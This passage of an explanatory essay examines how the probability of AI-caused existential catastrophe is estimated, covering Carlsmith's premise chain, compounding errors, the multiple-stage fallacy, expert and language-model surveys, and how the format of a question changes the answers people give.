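These are not anyone's current estimates. A person who learns that premise 1 came true decades before the deadline should also reconsider the later premises. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems, and Soares said the odds would be much better if human-level AI came after 2070. But early arrival also helps, because researchers can study real systems instead of imagined ones.

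Premises 3 to 6 are still matters of judgement. Researchers have seen AI systems misbehave, but this doesn't show how hard it would be to make far more capable ones safe. No AI system has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, though premise 4 covers the period up to 2070.

### How errors compound

Suppose a chain has six small probabilities, and each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. On a scale of factors, independent errors grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the typical error in the product is a factor of

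$$3^{\sqrt{6}} \approx 15.$$

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean anything from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 70. titotal adds that multiplying many independently uncertain numbers tends to give a lognormal distribution, with values spread over many orders of magnitude. This is one reason estimates of existential risk differ so widely.

It is generous to assume that the six errors are independent. If they all go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 729. People who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the others, and in the reviewers' answers, 13 of the 15 pairs of premises are positively correlated. A dozen reviewers are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if a reviewer's general outlook affects every answer.

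The factor of 15 doesn't apply directly to Carlsmith's chain, because probabilities of 40% to 95% can't be three times too low. Raising all six to 100% would multiply the total by only about 19, but lowering them could shrink it by any factor. This is why Thorstad's estimate could be 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, while Soares's, which was close to the maximum, was only about 15 times higher.

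### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an event into steps can also make the estimate too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from the early "free-for-all" through the first state contests to the "endgame", and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal notes that Silver later acknowledged the estimate had been much too low.

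Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used Silver's forecast as a clear example of a general mistake. One failure can't prove that a method is biased, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the same mistake, points out a more specific fault. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

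Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each stage 40% of the time. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes is more likely to be strong, so the chances for the later stages should rise to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. The chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times what six stages at 50% would give. After four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's figure for Trump. Multiplying the chances was fine, but leaving every stage at 50% was a mistake.

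Soares objected to Carlsmith's report on the grounds that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step, a chain of *n* steps will tend to give about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement is not an independent check.

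The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Soares supposed, as an example, that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent and careful. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Someone choosing these numbers could feel just as modest as someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

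Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a competent community might manage in less than 20 years. The same kind of reply applies to his own chain, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He accepted this and added a percentage point or two for such cases.

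We can roughly gauge the size of the bias from people who estimated the same risk in more than one way. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from a quick attempt at six. In a survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the product of the typical answers for each step was 18.7%, while the typical direct answer was 23.2%. For the superforecasters, the product was lower than the direct answer by a factor of five, though multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' own products. Splitting the estimate into more steps lowered the answer in every case, but usually by much less than a factor of two. An effect of that size can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and his critics on either side. The error could also be in the direct answers.

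In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defended the method against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he had little reason to look for extra steps to justify a low answer. He argued that listing the steps makes people think through a large, uncertain question and helps them avoid planning too optimistically. That seems right, provided they reconsider each number as if the earlier steps had happened.

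### "Dissolving" AI risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which a health economist wrote for a funder's prize, drew on the survey of 42 people to argue that using a single number for each step hides the most important fact, which is how much people disagree about that number. The respondents were readers of three websites where AI risk is a common topic. They answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed human-level AI would be invented, had no 2070 deadline, and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control.

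The essay borrowed its method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, often from a different person each time. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats the whole process 5,000 times. One low answer keeps the product low, because no other answer can be above 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

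Just over half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The essay concluded from this that we probably live in a low-risk world. Its headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4.

Readers of the version on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this choice of average. Under their questioning the author gave further results, which separate the effect of the average from the effect of mixing different people's answers:

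| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average, which changes the result by a factor of six or more. Mixing the answers changes it by less than a factor of two.

The ordinary mean also shows that uncertainty alone did not lower the estimate. When the computer picks the answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however widely the answers vary. The product of the six ordinary means was 9.74%, and the mean of 5,000 random mixtures was 9.65%.

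The essay had instead described a fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, which gives great weight to extreme answers. For 50% and 99.9% it is 97%, while the ordinary mean is 75%. The 18.7% came from averaging the answers to each step before multiplying, and it was high because many of those answers were close to 100%. Multiplying first and then averaging gave 1.6%, because many of the products were close to zero.

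One commenter, who worked for the foundation behind the prize but had no part in judging it, used a bet to argue for the ordinary mean. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and otherwise lose $20. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two cases are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse a profitable bet.

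The author and another commenter replied that the geometric mean of odds has done well in large tests of methods for combining forecasts. It may be a good way to pool opinions, but the bet shows why the essay's 1.6% is the wrong number for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Mixing different people's answers caused a separate problem. In another commenter's example, Aida gives 10% to each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, so their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures combine some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's, which gives a set of views that neither holds. The author called this correlation between a person's answers the strongest objection to the method, but thought the correlations in the survey were too small to overturn the main result.

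The low figure also depended on a few respondents. Ten of the 42 gave at least one step a probability below 10%. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

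## Surveys of experts and of AI models

The 42 respondents in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* came from only three websites, so their views may not be typical of other people's. Surveys of AI researchers are meant to avoid this problem by covering a whole profession. The largest to include a question about extinction had thousands of respondents in 2023, and the median answer for extinction or something comparably bad was 5%. This result is fairly good evidence of what AI researchers say, but much weaker evidence about the risk itself.

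### Early polls

The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered a question about an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and its mean probability was 18%. The four groups they asked gave quite different answers:

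| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The conference groups gave the highest probabilities and were the most willing to reply. If each group had counted equally, the mean would have been 14%.

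The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many sceptics felt the same way, the survey missed them. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer and got three more responses, too few to draw conclusions from. They stressed that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to make well-founded predictions.

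### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a much larger survey from October 2023. A team led from the research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

Respondents who reached the extinction question saw one of three wordings, chosen at random:

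| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so the median estimate for extinction through loss of control should be no higher than the median for extinction from AI overall, but it is twice as high. The medians exaggerate the difference between the answers. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% on the general question and 51% on the narrower one, and crossing the halfway mark was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

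On the general question, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the 5% median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in 20 answered 0% and at least one in 20 answered 70% or more. Quoting only the 5% as the view of AI researchers leaves out this wide disagreement.

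Nearly all the respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as in the team's 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the mean was 9%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median for a similar question was 2%.

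Newspaper headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. This simplified the result, because the extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents' comments suggest that the share is low. Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but the *FAQ*, dated October 2025, still lists its results as "coming soon".

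### The people who did not reply

A response rate of 15% is about normal for a survey of this size, but it leaves the opinions of the other 85% unknown. If their opinions differ from those of the people who replied, the results have non-response bias, which a large sample does not prevent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection, in which the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question with a median between 40% and 60%.

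A small response bias would be enough to move the 2023 median. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with this view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up only half of the researchers contacted, and with any larger difference the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up less than a third.

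To prevent this, the organisers described the topic in their invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

They also used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women only 66% as common. Most of these characteristics had little to do with how people answered. Researchers who had studied in Asia were an exception. They gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment and were less likely to reply, so a perfectly representative sample might have given slightly higher figures.

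The most persuasive check is AI Impacts' analysis of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried about extinction, so committed activists can't be the source of the 5%.

Subtler biases remain possible. Someone who has never thought about extinction but finds AI faintly alarming may be more likely to open an email about its future. A 1.4-fold difference in reply rates is also no larger than the one the team found between industry and academia. AI Impacts suggests testing this further by paying some people far more than $50 and measuring the effect. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them gave reasons that included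 wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. A true median of 2% or 3% seems compatible with all this evidence, but a median close to zero would require a much stronger bias than the checks suggest.

### The Delphi study of 2026

In a Delphi study, researchers question the same panel over several rounds. Members answer anonymously and give reasons, then see each other's responses and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for eminent members to sway the rest, and the exchange can clear up disagreements that arise only because members read a definition differently.

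*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, including false information, unemployment and cyberattacks, and divided their probability for each among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy.

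The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, the mean probability stayed above 10% for five risks.

These figures are alarming, but they are not estimates of extinction. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. The financial threshold could be met with far fewer deaths, since Hurricane Katrina would have passed it. A panel member could, without contradiction, give a 20% probability to harm on this scale and zero to extinction. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together, because the categories overlap. For instance, an AI system that helped to design a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

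Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, and say they chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparing risks. They also warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

In another expert survey, estimates varied widely with the severity of the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, a threshold still well short of extinction, the median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, these figures rise to 2% and 10%.

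### A survey of 241 language models

Members of a Delphi panel see each other's answers, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had no contact. The problem is much worse when every answer comes from largely the same source, as in Kauk's study.

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked language models the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' answers varied less than the human researchers' answers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23.

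If these were 241 independent measurements of the risk, the standard error of their mean would be

$$\frac{4.6}{\sqrt{241}} \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points,}$$

and we could be confident that the risk was very close to 10%. But they are nothing of the kind. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk regards the 10% as plausibly an average of what humans have written, shaped by further training. There was no shortage of tens to copy, including Ord's, Christiano's and the 2023 median for losing control.

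Shared errors can make a large sample almost worthless. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten, and adding thousands more would never get them past ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, and the narrow spread can't reveal it, because a mistake that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount.

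Kauk did find some patterns that copying wouldn't obviously produce. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's answer rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models gave estimates that were closer to one another but no higher. Kauk suggests that recent models may draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, but notes that they may just share more training data. One could test this by training models on text with the published estimates removed and asking them the same question.

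People also share sources, though less completely than AI models do. AI researchers read the same news and go to the same conferences, and the 2023 survey's invitation linked to the earlier surveys. The unchanged median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is therefore mostly evidence that opinion in the profession was stable, rather than three separate confirmations of the risk.

### Whether researchers have grounds for their answers

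Expert surveys are useful for correcting mistaken beliefs about what a profession thinks. AI Impacts points out that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey refutes that claim. It also shows that the profession as a whole is not in a panic. Although 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, 55% thought that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

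These surveys don't establish whether the respondents have good reasons for their numbers. A survey of cardiologists about survival after a heart attack would be informative because they have seen many patients and learned how they fared. AI researchers have never observed a catastrophe like the one they are asked about, and knowing how to train a model doesn't tell them whether societies can control it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

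Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the answers differ too widely for many to be close to the truth. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when each guess contains some information and the errors mostly cancel, but not when the respondents lack relevant evidence or are all wrong in the same direction. We can't determine from the survey data which is the case here.

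The respondents' other forecasts cast doubt on their reliability. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

We can check some of the survey's shorter-range forecasts more directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known. One forecast about mathematics is now close to being resolved. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize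 problems, without human help within 27 years. By late 2026, AI systems were proving long-open conjectures, though people guided some of the work. This doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed some chance of an early date, but it suggests that the profession badly underestimated the speed of its own technology. That error doesn't tell us whether 5% is too high or too low, since researchers can misjudge when a technology will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it will be.

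## How much precision the numbers can carry

An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 3% may mean exactly 3%, and would disagree with a colleague who said 2%. They may mean only that the chance is a few per cent, well above one in a thousand. Or they may mainly want to rank this danger above another that they put at 0.1%. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal. Precise percentages carry information in forecasts of ordinary politics, but for extinction, asking the question differently changed the typical answer by a factor of 750,000.

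### What rounding costs

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to introduce a long-running dispute. Many foreign-policy analysts prefer phrases like "a fair chance" because they think numbers would suggest more rigour than anyone has. If they are right, making precise forecasts vaguer should reduce their accuracy only slightly.

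Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments run for an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few wide bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With three bins, for example, any forecast below 33% became 16.7%.

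They then compared accuracy before and after, using the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. On average, rounding made the scores worse by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
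|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding reduced the superforecasters' accuracy by far the most, but their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 16.7% raises the error to 0.028, about 70 times as much, although both forecasts call the event unlikely. For untrained people working alone, seven bins were almost as good as the full scale.

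The ability to make useful fine distinctions between probabilities was correlated with forecasting skill, practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability. Education and numeracy made little difference after controlling for skill. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach experts to give better probability estimates.

Even good forecasters don't need every percentage point. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that tournament forecasters used between 22 and 30 different values in a year on average, not many more than the 21 multiples of 5%. Friedman and colleagues estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bins, each roughly nine points wide. That estimate is cautious, and superforecasters were more precise than that near zero. When the team rounded their forecasts of 14%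 or less to the middle of that range, their scores got worse by 86% on average. For forecasters in general, the same change made the average score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the median, probably because some people were too sure that things wouldn't happen.

These results don't support conclusions about extinction forecasts. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't generalize from their data to forecasts over several years. They also tested no scale finer than whole percentage points, so the study doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%.

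The Brier score is barely affected by errors between very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in a million. The error worsens the forecaster's score by about 0.000001 on average, while saying 30% when the truth is 20% worsens it by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. But if the event is the death of all 8 billion people, the forecaster's error lowers the estimate of expected deaths from 8 million to 8,000. A person could have an excellent tournament record and still be unable to tell such small probabilities apart, which is the skill that matters most here.

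The study supports distinguishing 20% from 30% in a skilled forecaster's prediction about next month's politics. There is no comparable evidence for the second digit of 0.38%, the median probability of extinction by AI that superforecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Even the order of magnitude of an existential risk is hard to estimate. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. Possible comparisons included the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Different ways of combining and interpreting these comparisons gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

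A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT found a much larger gap, this one caused by how the question was asked. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their medians fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. It then showed respondents from the same sample examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

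| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For a population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

Nobody knows whether either answer is right. Because they are 750,000 times apart, at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 870 (the square root of 750,000) or more. The low answer is hard to defend as a considered judgement. If a risk of 1 in 15 million for the rest of this century stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, over twice as long as there have been animals on land. But that is not a reason to trust the 5%, which came from the same pool of people and changed as soon as the form did.

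titotal puts the gap down to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In one well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a roulette wheel produce a high number. The lightning example could have pulled answers about extinction down in the same way. But percentages may pull answers up, because the ones we meet in daily life are nearly all between 1 and 100.

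Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the survey in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of, in which case their "1 in 30 million" was not a measurement.

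Percentages can be just as imprecise. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When asked whether that meant zero, she said no and suggested about 15%.

### Was it the format or the examples?

The second form changed both the answer format and the information people saw, so the survey can't show which change mattered. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one giving percentages after seeing the examples and one filling in "1 in X" without them.

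Earlier experiments suggest that both matter. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, asked people about unlikely hazards using different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". Some participants also saw a risk ladder (a chart of hazards in order of probability) or a few other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the size of the answers, and neither aid reduced that effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and changed estimates of more likely events less. It therefore seems likely that the examples in the institute's survey corrected some exaggeration, while the new format moved the answers for no good reason.

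The format also affects people who only read a probability. Earlier experiments, summarised by Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), found that people judge a risk of "1 in 200" to be greater than one of "5 in 1000", although the two are equal. If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, someone who wants to convey that it is tiny may choose a bigger X. This could explain part of the fall in the survey, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000.

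Examples can also push answers up. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so one comparison took her from at least 20 times too low to nearly right. Karger cautioned that nobody knew whether such comparisons help on average. This one was also unusually good, since both hazards kill people every year and the deaths are recorded.

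As of that interview, in September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. In a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees expected the effect to be smaller for these groups, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' answers fell by only three orders of magnitude, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would drop from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

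Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about events of low and medium probability. It uses questions with known answers, so the team can check which format gives the most accurate estimates. With a few hundred participants so far, some formats were doing better than others, though Karger wasn't yet sure the result would hold. Even if one format clearly works best for events like lightning, it might not work for an event that has never happened.

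The closest thing to a test on experts is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median ranged only from 5% to 10% across three randomly assigned wordings. Wording had a much smaller effect than in the public survey, but the wordings also differed much less. No version gave the researchers examples of rare events or asked them for "1 in X", so the result doesn't show that their answers would stay stable under those changes.

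Forecasters may also sometimes be answering a slightly different question from the one they were asked. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000, which would take the loss of 99.99994% of 8 billion people. A commenter on a later institute post guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of between 99% and 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. If the guess is right, their estimates are too high for extinction, though they might be good estimates for the disaster they had in mind.

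### Ignorance does not make something likely

Someone who knows very little about a risk can arrive at a number like 5% by trying to be modest. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption, one large enough to make the ground above it collapse, in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that there won't be an eruption, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

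Ed has treated his ignorance as evidence that the eruption is fairly likely. He could have found the problem with two checks that require no geology. If he applied the same rule to 20 volcanoes he knew equally little about, giving each a 5% chance and treating them as independent, he would have to believe there is a 64% chance that at least one will erupt on this scale within 50 years. A 5% chance every 50 years also means an eruption about once every 1,000 years, which should have struck him as far too often.

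People can set small probabilities too high even in serious discussions. titotal quotes a forum post about technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could also use to steer one towards the Earth. According to the post, it seems overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because very few people want to kill billions, the project would need dozens or hundreds of them to cooperate, and hitting a planet is harder than missing it. The rarity of such people is the weakest of these reasons, because one person in 10,000 would still be 800,000 people worldwide. The need for a large, expensive and secret conspiracy is much more convincing, and together the reasons justify a number well below 1 in 10,000.

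A probability of 5% needs reasons like these just as a smaller one does. AI has nothing like an eruption rate to check a guess against, so it is hard to tell whether a number came from an argument or from modesty alone. Carlsmith's 5% avoids Ed's mistake because it came from six premises with a case for each, and a critic has to dispute those.

### Rare events are still possible

The opposite mistake is to round a small chance down to zero. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes both errors. In most situations, people ignore very unlikely events or treat them as impossible, but when asked about one, they tend to greatly overestimate its probability. Surveys about extinction ask people about such an event, so there is reason to suspect that their estimates are too high.

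*How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) proposes that people give too much weight to low probabilities because they sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". On this account, going from impossible to 1 in a million feels like a bigger step than going from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, because it moves the event from "not happening" to "a chance". The second step makes the event 1,000 times more likely, but the event stays in the same category.

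Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell a 0.000001% risk of catastrophe from a 0.001% risk, we should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger one. A commenter on Morris's post objected that people rarely think about anything as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they are far more likely to say 0.001% when they mean something smaller than to make the opposite mistake. If so, the precautionary rule would raise estimates that are already too high.

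That seems plausible for numbers people give off the top of their heads. It is less plausible for the tiny probabilities in technical reports, since an overlooked flaw in the calculation can make the real risk far greater than the stated one. The institute planned to study the question empirically, by checking whether top forecasters' judgements of tiny probabilities contradict each other and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer.

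### Whether the order survives

Relative estimates hold up better than absolute ones, at least within one survey. In the public survey, the median for extinction by AI was 40% of the median for all extinction when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in "1 in X". Both medians were far lower in the "1 in X" format, but the ratio between them changed little. Because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, its median had to be no higher than the total, but it didn't have to stay at about half.

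*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the pessimists, at the 95th percentile, with the optimists, at the 5th. Excluding answers of zero, the pessimists' estimates were between 66,500 and 489,000 times higher, depending on the hazard. But at the same level of optimism or pessimism, AI was rated a greater extinction risk than nuclear war, and nuclear war a greater one than natural hazards. Forecasters who disagreed widely about the size of the risks could still agree on their order.

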